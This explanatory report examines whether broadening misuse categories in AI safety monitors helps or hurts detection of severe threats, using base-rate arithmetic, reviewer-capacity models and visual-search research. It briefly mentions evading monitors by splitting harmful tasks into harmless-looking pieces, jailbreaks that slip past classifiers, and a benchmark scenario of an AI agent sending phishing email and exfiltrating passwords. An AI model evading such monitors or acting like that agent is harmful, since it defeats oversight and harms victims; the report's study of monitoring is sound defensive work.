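# Does broadening misuse categories make AI safety monitoring worse at catching real threats?

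## What do AI misuse monitors do, and what does it mean to broaden them?

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid uses such as weapons development, malware, fraud and harassment, and they run misuse monitors, systems that look for users who break these rules. A monitor usually consists of classifiers, which are smaller AI models that score traffic for signs of harm, and people who review what the classifiers flag. Each kind of harmful use a monitor looks for is a misuse category, and the full list of categories with their definitions is a harm taxonomy.

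Broadening a misuse monitor means adding categories, widening the definition of an existing one, or lowering the threshold at which the monitor triggers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of words). Nearly all such traffic is harmless, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Critics think broadening makes the most serious cases harder to find, while defenders think many of those cases would be missed without it.

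### From a request to an action

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to change a program so that antivirus software no longer detects it. The user could be a criminal, or a security tester a company hired to attack its own network. Requests like this are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

A misuse monitor starts with a written policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four tiers: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It prohibits antivirus evasion because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do, though it concedes that defenders regularly use such techniques. Policies like this also shape the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, for biology, staff write rules separating allowed from restricted content, develop training data from those rules, and train the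 classifier on that data.

The classifier then scores the request. OpenAI's free moderation model for developers, described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. A threshold determines which scores become flags, and someone has to choose it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), for example, tests a monitor that scores each item on 14 categories. The testers took the highest of the 14 scores and chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. At that threshold the monitor caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, so on this test set harm was easier to recognise in a model's answer than in a user's question.

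If the antivirus request scores above the threshold on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the system usually falls back to a less capable model and notifies the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, so text the user never typed can cause the switch. Other systems block the request instead. The monitor in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* checks the text and images that go into the image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

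A company can also let the request through and review it later. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries across an account, which helps it find influence operations that look like violations only in aggregate. OpenAI sends flagged accounts and conversations to trained staff, who read them in context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, and it notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

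The last of these steps came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned an account of hers about eight months before the shooting without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers had looked at the account and found no credible and imminent planning that met the threshold for a referral.

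### Blocking and alerting

A blocking classifier stops or reroutes a request immediately, without human review. An alert waits in a review queue for a person or a stronger model to judge it. The difference determines who loses out when the monitor flags a harmless case (a false positive). If a classifier blocks the hired tester, the tester loses time or gets a weaker answer. If it only raises an alert, a reviewer loses time and the tester notices nothing.

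The complaint that broad categories bury severe cases therefore applies mainly to alerting. A company needs more staff to read ten times as many alerts, but not to block ten times as many requests, although the extra blocking makes its product less useful. Some systems both block and alert. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer whose suspicious traffic exceeds a set level can lose access to a model while OpenAI reviews the activity. If the developer's organisation does not give each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access.

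Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Of 398,000 appeals, about 42,000 succeeded, which is roughly one appeal in ten but only 0.4% of all bans. Successful appeals are a minimum count of mistaken bans, since many people never appeal. The ban total also includes breaches other than misuse, such as use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so it is a poor measure of severe threats.

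### The basic measures

The table gives invented results for a monitor that looks for one misuse category in 10,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the category | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the category's share of all traffic (here 1%). Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the monitor flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (495 of 9,900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the category (80 of 575, or about 14%). The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the monitor flags (5.75%).

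Precision depends on the base rate, which makes test results easy to misread because misuse is rare in real traffic and common in benchmarks. In one part of the benchmark from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful, so the monitor in the table would reach a precision of about 94% there. The paper therefore reports recall at a fixed limit on false positives, and treats that limit as dependent on how much a company can review.

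Recall can also be much lower for one kind of threat than it is overall. *Iris Content Guard* reports recall of 61.1% for requests about chemical weapons, compared with 78.6% for all harmful requests. Precision, meanwhile, doesn't measure how severe the flagged cases are. The severe share of alerts does this by measuring the percentage of all alerts that are severe threats. If 2 of the 575 alerts in the table are severe, the severe share is 0.35%. Adding a spam category would lower that share, even if the category were accurate enough to raise overall precision.

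Flagging more content does not always catch more abuse. In early tests with partner companies, a new OpenAI classifier for child sexual abuse images flagged 48% fewer images but caught the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Precision roughly doubled with no loss of recall. A better classifier can therefore save reviewers some of the time that a broader taxonomy would take.

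### Three ways to broaden a monitor

A company can broaden a monitor by adding a category. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 screen for offensive hacking and dual-use biology, but also for distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train another model) and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models. Each added category produces its own alerts or blocks, independently of the others.

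A developer can widen the definition of an existing category. In biology, Anthropic was mainly worried about weapons development, but it launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. It narrowed the classifier two months later.

A developer can also broaden a monitor by lowering the threshold at which it triggers. In cybersecurity, Anthropic set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this range of blocked but probably harmless requests a "safety margin". Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

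In practice the last two overlap, and Anthropic also describes its launch classifier for biology in terms of a safety margin. The distinction still matters when interpreting statistics. Suppose a monitor flags a patient's question about a lab result. If the company has widened the category to cover all of biology, the flag is correct and precision goes up. If the category is still bioweapons and the company has lowered the threshold, the same flag is a false positive. The patient's experience and the number of weapons developers caught are the same in both cases.

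Broadening can also happen after classification. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of a planned attack. OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account under the new criteria. The change sends more of the classifiers' existing flags to the police without requiring new ones.

### What counts as a severe threat

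In this report, a severe threat is a case that could lead to grave harm, such as a user working towards a biological weapon, planning a killing, or preparing to sabotage a water system. A minor case breaks the policy but could not lead to grave harm. Severity depends more on the case than on the category, since a category such as violent threats includes both angry boasts and real plans.

Severity also depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic illustrates this with a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated as serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. Not all harm taxonomies rank severity. The AI Harm Framework, published in 2023 by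 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lets users add categories of harm but leaves severity to future versions. A monitor built on such a list has no way to put the worst cases first.

### The two positions

The case against broad monitoring begins with reviewers' limited time. As Pramod and colleagues note, a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of benign traffic. If one team reviews every category, alerts about spam or crude language leave less time for alerts about weapons. Reviewers who dismiss trivial alerts all day may also tire, or come to expect that the next one is trivial too. To keep the queue manageable, the company may raise the alert threshold for every category, and so miss more of the most serious threats. Critics also worry that a classifier trained to recognise many kinds of harm may recognise each of them less well.

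Defenders of broad monitoring point out that nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a person might do with a general-purpose model. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 blog post, argues that monitors must therefore cover all potentially harmful content, including completely new kinds, while keeping the false positive rate low. Attackers can exploit a narrow list by splitting a harmful task into pieces that look harmless. Severe cases may also look minor at first. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless on its own and become worrying only as part of a pattern across conversations. A wide margin around harmful requests also offers some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

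Defenders of broader categories can cite Tumbler Ridge as a severe case that fell below a threshold set too high. Critics can answer that the classifier flagged the account, that a person read it, and that the failure was in the judgment, which more alerts would not have improved. O'Leary's letter is not enough to show which side is right, because it does not include a count of the similar accounts that reviewers were handling at the time. The two sides disagree largely about whether severe cases are missed before anyone sees them or afterwards.

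Published referral totals cannot show whether broadening misuse categories makes monitoring worse at catching real threats. From July to September 2026, OpenAI alerted the authorities to possible violence by its users over 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, for resulting arrests or for the conversations behind the referrals. A rise in referrals could mean better detection or just looser criteria.

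Recall on severe cases is a better measure, but it leaves out timing. Pramod and colleagues describe an AI agent that commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They would credit a monitor that first flags the transcript at message 25, but not one that first flags it at message 1, before any harm is visible, or at message 71, after the data is gone. They apply this test only to automated monitors. When the system includes reviewers, the company must also act on the flag in time, as the eight months before Tumbler Ridge showed. Deciding between the two positions would require measuring the share of severe threats that a company catches and acts on before the harm is done.

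## How does a broader category change the share of alerts that are real threats?

A company can act on a flagged threat only if someone reads the alert in time. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real threats, but the number of threats that reviewers miss also depends on how many alerts they can read and in what order.

### Bayes' rule applied to alerts

Let b be the base rate of a category, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. Real cases make up a share b of all conversations, and the monitor flags a share r of them, so true alerts amount to b × r of all traffic. Harmless conversations make up the remaining 1 − b, so false alerts amount to (1 − b) × f. Precision is therefore:

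precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When misuse is rare, the ratio of true to false alerts is close to b × r ÷ f, where b is the share of conversations that are misuse, r is the share of misuse the monitor flags, and f is the share of harmless conversations it flags. If a monitor is a thousand times more likely to flag a real case than a harmless one, but harmless conversations outnumber real cases by a million to one, it still raises about a thousand false alerts for each true one.

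People tend to overlook b, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson then applied the rule to intrusion detection, the automated search of computer records for break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen users and one security officer, where the computers log 100,000 events a day and two of those events are intrusions. A detector that catches both, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, gives the officer two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of about 66%. Precision falls only to 58% if recall falls to 70%, but it falls to 2% even with perfect recall if the false alarm rate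 rises to 1 in 1,000, because the officer then gets 100 false alarms a day.

Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system's false alarm rate limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. In the published results he reviewed, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than would be acceptable at his hypothetical site.

One officer might well manage to check 100 alarms a day, so the calculation does not show that the officer would miss anything. Axelsson believed that officers would learn to ignore an alarm that was usually false, but noted that nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection. His model also covers only one kind of intrusion and leaves out the correct but trivial alerts that a broader harm taxonomy adds.

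Erbacher (2022) repeated the exercise in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* for a network that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day, a volume documented in 2011. That is about 120 million packets an hour. If a tool wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a figure he thought typical and perhaps optimistic, it produces 442,699 false alerts an hour. An analyst can check about 12 an hour, so the network would need about 36,900 analysts on each shift, or 147,568 over four shifts, to handle the false alerts from that one tool.

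The result depends heavily on what counts as one item. Erbacher counted packets, and he accepted that the problem is smaller when a tool analyses whole sessions. Similarly, if an AI company's monitor scores each message in a 20-message conversation separately, it has 20 chances to raise a false alarm, and one abusive user can set off many alerts for the same act. In a survey of security executives that Erbacher cites, 64% of alerts were redundant, so a company may be able to shorten its queue considerably by merging duplicates.

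These problems are hard to see in laboratory tests. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained a detector for attacks that misuse a computer's own system tools. Its precision and recall each averaged about 99% on test data. On a live stream of commands, it produced far more false positives than Stamp had expected, which he attributed to the low base rate of attacks. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of them and unsuitable performance measures in a third.

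Precision can depend heavily on what counts as a correct alert, so a published figure may not describe the alerts that a person would have to read. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine intrusion detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a precision of about 94% under a scoring rule that counted an alarm as correct if it was within two links of a known attack. Only seven of its 994 alarms were themselves labelled as attacks.

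### A worked example

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million conversations a day, 10 of which are severe threats. Its monitor looks only for those threats, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The company then adds a category for minor misuse, which has 10,000 real cases a day. The detector for this category also has 90% recall, but a false positive rate of 0.5%. The table ignores overlap between the categories, so each alert counts only once.

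| Per day | Narrow monitor | Added category | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| True alerts | 9 | 9,000 | 9,009 |
| False alerts | 5,000 | 49,950 | 54,950 |
| All alerts | 5,009 | 58,950 | 63,959 |
| Precision against the policy | 0.18% | 15% | 14% |
| Severe share of alerts | 1 in 557 | none | 1 in 7,107 |

The numbers of real cases are hypothetical, but the error rates are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a classifier system tested on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than the flag rate.

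Adding the category raises precision from 0.18% to 14%, because policy violations become a thousand times more common while false alerts increase only elevenfold. But the share of alerts that are severe threats falls by a factor of almost 13, because the larger set of alerts contains the same 9 severe threats as before. A company that published only its precision would appear to have made its monitor nearly 80 times better.

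Accuracy, the share of all conversations that a monitor classifies correctly, would be even more misleading. Under the narrow policy, a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about all but 10 of the 10 million conversations. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure for intrusion detection because it counts correctly ignoring a harmless item as much as catching an attack.

### How many threats reviewers reach

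Suppose the company's reviewers can read 5,000 alerts a day. With the narrow monitor, they read almost the whole queue and see about 9 severe threats a day. If the new alerts join the same queue and reviewers read it in random order, they reach only about 8% of it and see 0.7 severe threats a day. Over a week, that is about 5 severe threats instead of 63.

The same reviewers would confirm about 704 policy violations a day, up from 9. A manager who judged the team by confirmed violations would see a large improvement, even though the company would now be missing most of its severe threats.

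The company could instead put alerts from the original detector in a separate queue and have reviewers read that queue first. They would again see about 9 severe threats a day, but this queue would take up all their time, so the 58,950 new alerts would go unread. If reviewers split their time equally between the two queues, they would see about 4.5 severe threats and 382 cases of minor misuse. A separate queue lets the company decide which cases to miss, but reviewers still wouldn't have time to read every alert.

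At the rate Erbacher used for network alerts, the company would need 666 reviewers working eight-hour days to read every alert, almost 13 times the 52 it would need otherwise. Conversations might take more or less time to judge than network alerts, but the ratio would be the same if the new alerts took as long to read as the old ones.

Separate queues also require some way to tell which alerts might be severe. A company can use the detector's label for this when it adds a new category, but not when it widens an existing one. If a bioweapons category grows to include all of biology, a student's homework and a weapons project get the same label, and the company needs a separate measure of severity to sort them.

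In general, the average number of severe threats that reviewers see is:

severe threats seen = threats × recall × min(1, capacity ÷ alerts)

The last term is the share of the queue that reviewers read, which cannot exceed 1. "Alerts" means every alert in the queue that contains the severe threats. The formula assumes that reviewers read alerts in an order unrelated to severity.

If there are more alerts than reviewers can read, the number of severe threats they see equals their capacity multiplied by the severe share of alerts, so it falls whenever that share falls. If reviewers can read every alert, the severe share has no effect and only recall matters. The fall from 1 in 557 to 1 in 7,107 could therefore make the company miss most of the severe threats it would otherwise have seen, or none of them, depending on how many alerts its reviewers can read.

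Comparing daily totals of alerts and reviewer hours can make capacity look more adequate than it is, because reviewers must be at work when the alerts arrive. Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, simulated fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, if no analyst has decided by then, the alert expires and the payment goes through. Under one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of them expired. When the bank scheduled the same number of working hours to match the times at which alerts arrived, 2% expired.

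### When better recall outweighs more alerts

In the worked example, broadening catches no additional severe threats. Defenders of broad monitoring expect it to catch some, so the comparison should allow recall to rise. Let r₁ be recall on severe threats and A₁ the number of alerts before the change, with r₂ and A₂ the same quantities afterwards, and let C be the number of alerts that reviewers can read. Applying the formula before and after shows that reviewers see more severe threats when:

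r₂ ÷ r₁ > max(A₂, C) ÷ max(A₁, C)

If reviewers can read every alert both before and after the change, any increase in recall means they catch more real threats. If there were already more alerts than they could read, they catch more threats only if recall grows by a larger factor than the number of alerts. If the change itself creates more alerts than they can read, recall has to grow by a factor greater than the new number of alerts divided by the number they can read.

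A monitor that already has high recall has little room to meet this condition when the queue is full, because recall cannot exceed 100%. Starting from 90%, recall can grow by a factor of at most 1.11. The company in the example could therefore add no more than about 557 alerts and still meet the condition, but the new category adds 58,950. Even if the new category raised recall on severe threats to 100%, reviewers who read the shared queue at random would see about 0.8 severe threats a day, down from 9.

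Such a large increase in alerts could be worthwhile only if the narrow monitor had been catching less than 8% of severe threats. That is possible if the narrow categories leave large gaps, but it is hard to check because a company has no list of the threats its monitor missed. Broadening the categories is much easier to defend when reviewers have spare time or severe alerts have their own queue, because then even a small gain in recall matters.

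When there are already more alerts than reviewers can check, broadening a category helps if severe threats make up a larger share of the new alerts than of the old ones. In the example, only 1 existing alert in 557 is severe. A small new category that produced 100 alerts a day, including one severe threat that the old monitor missed, would easily meet this condition.

Lowering an existing detector's threshold will usually fail the test. If the detector's scores are informative, conversations just below the old threshold are less likely to be severe than those above it. The curve that plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate supports the same conclusion. Axelsson explains that this curve should have no dips, which implies that each further rise in false positives brings a smaller gain in recall.

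If reviewers read alerts at random, the best threshold is therefore the one that produces as many alerts as they can review. If it is higher, they run out of alerts while threats go unflagged, and if it is lower, they spend more of their time on alerts that are less likely to be severe.

Pramod and colleagues set the limit on false positives in their benchmark at 10%, which would mean about a million false alerts a day for the company in the example. They also found that a company cannot always get the rate it wants by adjusting the threshold. In one set of tests, one of their monitors gave its maximum score to about a quarter of harmless transcripts, so any threshold low enough to flag anything would have flagged those too.

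### How false positives add up over several detectors

A broad monitor often combines several detectors, each with its own false positive rate. If their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless conversation sets off at least one of n detectors is:

1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

When the individual false positive rates are small, the combined rate is close to their sum, f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ. Fourteen detectors with a false positive rate of 0.05% each would together flag about 0.7% of harmless conversations, or roughly 70,000 out of 10 million. If the detectors tend to wrongly flag the same conversations, the total would be lower, but never lower than the number flagged by the detector with the highest false positive rate.

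*Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applied the same formula to medical tests. It covered people who follow US screening guidelines for five cancers and six sexually transmitted diseases throughout their lives. In the baseline groups, the chance of at least one false positive was 85.5% for women and 38.9% for men. For men who also had routine prostate tests, it was 74.2%.

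The number of tests affected false positives less than each test's false positive rate and how often people took it. A single prostate test has a false positive rate of about 10%, while HIV and gonorrhoea tests have rates of about 0.2%. By the same reasoning, an AI company could create fewer false alerts by adding several detectors with low false positive rates than by adding one with a high rate.

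Madhavan, Hackshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Burden of False Positives and Implementation Costs*, modelled two ways of screening 100,000 American adults for the same ten cancers. One used a separate blood test for each cancer, with a false positive rate of 11% per test, and the other used a single test for all ten, with a rate of 0.5%. The separate tests found 412 cancers and produced 93,289 false positives, a precision of 0.44%. The single test found 298 cancers and produced 497 false positives, a precision of 38%. GRAIL, a company that sells a multi-cancer test, funded the study, and all the blood tests were hypothetical.

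Which approach finds more cancers depends on how many positive results doctors can follow up. If they can investigate all of them, the separate tests find 114 more cancers than the single test. If they can investigate only 10,000, chosen at random, the separate tests find about 44 cancers, while the single test still finds the same 298.

*Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection* describes another advantage of a single test for several cancers, which is that it benefits from their combined prevalence. A single detector for a whole misuse policy would benefit from a higher base rate in the same way. But every cancer in the model is a serious disease, whereas most of the violations that raise the base rate may be minor. The detector's precision could therefore be high even if almost none of its alerts were for severe violations.

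### When lower precision becomes a missed threat

Threats are lost when severe alerts share a queue with other alerts and review capacity is fixed. Lower precision or a lower severe share does not lose a threat on its own. In the worked example, both monitors flag the same 9 severe threats, and a company with enough reviewers would see all of them, apart from any that tired reviewers misjudged. A separate queue for severe alerts would avoid the loss with 5,000 reviews a day, and keeping the shared queue with 13 times the capacity would also avoid it.

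When categories share a threshold, adding one can make a system miss threats even if it has no reviewers. The monitor in *Iris Content Guard* had one threshold for all 14 categories, set to flag at most 5% of safe items. Suppose a developer added a fifteenth category that often gave harmless text a high score. More safe items would cross the threshold, and the developer would have to raise it to stay within 5%. The monitor would then no longer flag a request about chemical weapons that had scored just above the old threshold. A blocking classifier with a shared threshold would have the same weakness.

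If a company shortens a long alert queue by raising every detector's threshold, it catches fewer severe threats as well as less minor misuse. If it raises only the new category's threshold, it still catches as many severe threats but misses more of the minor misuse it broadened the monitor to find.

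## What happens to human reviewers when there are more alerts and more kinds of them?

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every severe threat they open. In practice they miss some, so the number they catch is the number they open multiplied by the share they recognise. Broadening a monitor that has a single review queue could raise or lower that share. It could fall because severe threats become rarer among the alerts and reviewers have more kinds of misuse to look for, or rise because reviewers find violations of some kind more often. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects.

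### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners see. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found it with road hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions.

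In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that searchers often saw the rare target but answered "absent" out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Those who couldn't make corrections missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For those who could, misses rose from 4% to 10%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

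These searchers took less than three seconds per display on average. A person reading a conversation has more time and can usually reopen a case, so such slips should matter less. But professionals who work slowly also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since people may also take more care in a test. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence.

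*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers were much more reluctant to report one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true average is probably smaller than the published one.

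In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, 2% to 5% of displays contained a target. Severe threats can be much rarer than that in a misuse queue. In the earlier worked example, they made up about 0.18% of alerts even before the company added a category. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game with 78 banned items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers may therefore miss many severe threats because of their rarity even before a narrow monitor is broadened.

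### Several kinds of target

Airport screeners have to look for guns, knives and explosives in the same bag. In 2007 Menneer and colleagues found that people who searched for two dissimilar targets at once were slower and less accurate than people who searched for one, a loss known as the dual-target cost.

Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of relative prevalence on dual-target search for threat items*, also found that people were less accurate when they searched for two kinds of target at once. In their study, 18 students searched X-ray images for metal weapons, for home-made bombs, or for both. Each display had 12 objects and at most one target. The students' ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by a score called d′ that is zero for someone who is guessing, averaged 2.4 for metal weapons alone, 2.2 for bombs alone and 1.8 for both. For a searcher with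 no bias towards either answer, those scores would mean error rates of about 12%, 14% and 18%.

A decline in reviewers' ability to tell threats from harmless cases is harder to fix than a reluctance to escalate because threats are rare. A manager can tell reluctant reviewers to escalate more readily, and they will catch more threats but also raise more false alarms. Reviewers who have become worse at telling the two apart would make more errors however readily they escalate.

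Searching for two kinds of target at once hurts performance less when the targets are alike. Eye-tracking work that Godwin and colleagues cite found that people searching for one target looked mostly at objects resembling it, while people searching for two also wasted time on objects that resembled neither. But Menneer and colleagues found in 2009 that people can search for guns and knives as one category, because metal appears blue in X-ray images of luggage. Mestry, Menneer and colleagues (2017), in *Dual-target cost in visual search for multiple unfamiliar faces*, found that performance also dropped in all three of their experiments, so the effect is not limited to luggage. If it carries over to misuse review, a reviewer could probably look for phishing alongside other fraud with little loss of performance, but would lose more by combining fraud with biological weapons.

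A broad taxonomy also makes it more likely that one conversation contains two violations. Radiologists have long known that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to overlook a second, which they call satisfaction of search. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff studied this in 2010 by asking students to find T shapes, some obvious and some faint. According to Scientific American's *Airport Screeners*, students found both when the two kinds were equally common. When the obvious ones appeared two to three times as often, students were more likely to miss the faint ones. Similarly, a reviewer who finds harassment in a conversation might record it and move on without noticing a vaguer question about a victim's daily movements. If harassment were not on the list, the reviewer would have no reason to close the case after finding it.

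### Do common targets help people find rare ones?

Defenders of broad monitoring could argue that reviewing common violations, such as spam, makes reviewers better at finding severe threats. A reviewer who finds a real violation every few minutes has less reason to expect the next alert to be a false alarm. If the low-prevalence effect depended on how often people found any kind of target, adding spam to the queue would reduce it.

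Godwin and colleagues' experiment tested this idea. Half of all displays contained a target, but for some students one kind of target was nine times as common as the other. The students missed more metal weapons when these appeared in 5% of displays than in 45%, even though they were finding plenty of bombs. For bombs, the difference appeared only in a measure combining speed and accuracy. Each group had just six students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Godwin and colleagues suggested that people set a separate standard of evidence for each target, and warned that finding common banned items such as bottles of liquid could lead people to miss explosives.

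In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried adding common targets to help people find rare ones, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that this did not help. Of the seven experimental changes they made, only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, had any success, and these also increased false alarms.

Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, found a similar pattern in people who watched a screen of slowly changing items for several minutes at a time. When two target features appeared at different rates, people missed the rarer one more often. In another experiment, which measured vigilance separately, they were equally vigilant whether targets were frequent or rare. This counts against the idea that frequent alerts help by keeping reviewers vigilant, but the point is still in dispute. Dewis,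 Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

Extra targets can help people find rare ones if the two are similar. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones in which targets were rare. People found more of the real targets whether half or all of the added displays contained a target. When the targets were two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the added displays. Spam alerts would therefore do little to prepare a reviewer for a weapons request, though planted test cases about weapons might help.

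On present evidence, including common categories does not keep reviewers from missing rare threats, and having to look for more kinds of misuse probably makes reviewers slightly worse at recognizing threats. Limited capacity can cause larger losses. If recognition fell from 88% to 70%, as in the mammography study, reviewers would catch about a fifth fewer of the threats they open. In the example where a team could read 5,000 alerts a day, the shared queue cut the number of severe threats they opened by more than 90%.

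### When the idea of a threat expands

When real threats become rare, people can also start to see threats that are not there. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots on a scale from blue to purple and gradually reduced the share of dots in the blue half from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not stop it.

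A reviewer who reacted in this way would escalate too many cases, while the low-prevalence effect would make the same reviewer escalate too few. Which happens seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which people without feedback on their answers widened a category as examples of it became rarer. People who got feedback became more reluctant to put things in it. In more realistic searches, for road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed this reluctance but did not reliably make people widen the category.

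Attempts to extend the finding to more complex judgments have had mixed results. Clearer Thinking, which replicates psychology studies, repeated a later experiment on how people judge women's body sizes and found no statistically significant effect. The replication had 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original. In a reply published by Clearer Thinking (2024), the original researchers reanalysed the new data and put the chance of an effect in the predicted direction at 87%. This rose to nearly 100% only when they used results from their own earlier study as the starting point, so the higher figure is not independent support.

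Misuse reviewers rarely find out what a user they cleared did next, so they are more like the people who got no feedback. They might therefore escalate milder cases as the share of severe ones falls. They would then miss fewer threats but pass more work to investigators and the police, whose capacity is also limited. A company that checks its reviewers' decisions every day, and mostly confirms that dismissed alerts were harmless, could instead make them escalate less.

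### How reading conversations differs from searching images

None of these experiments tested people who review conversations with an AI model, and there are reasons to expect both smaller and larger effects on those reviewers. A classifier usually attaches a category to an alert, so a reviewer who opens one labelled "biological weapons" knows what to look for and needn't keep the whole taxonomy in mind. This should reduce the effect of searching for several targets, at least when the label is right. A user who is wrongly cleared may also trigger another alert, whereas a screener sees a bag only once.

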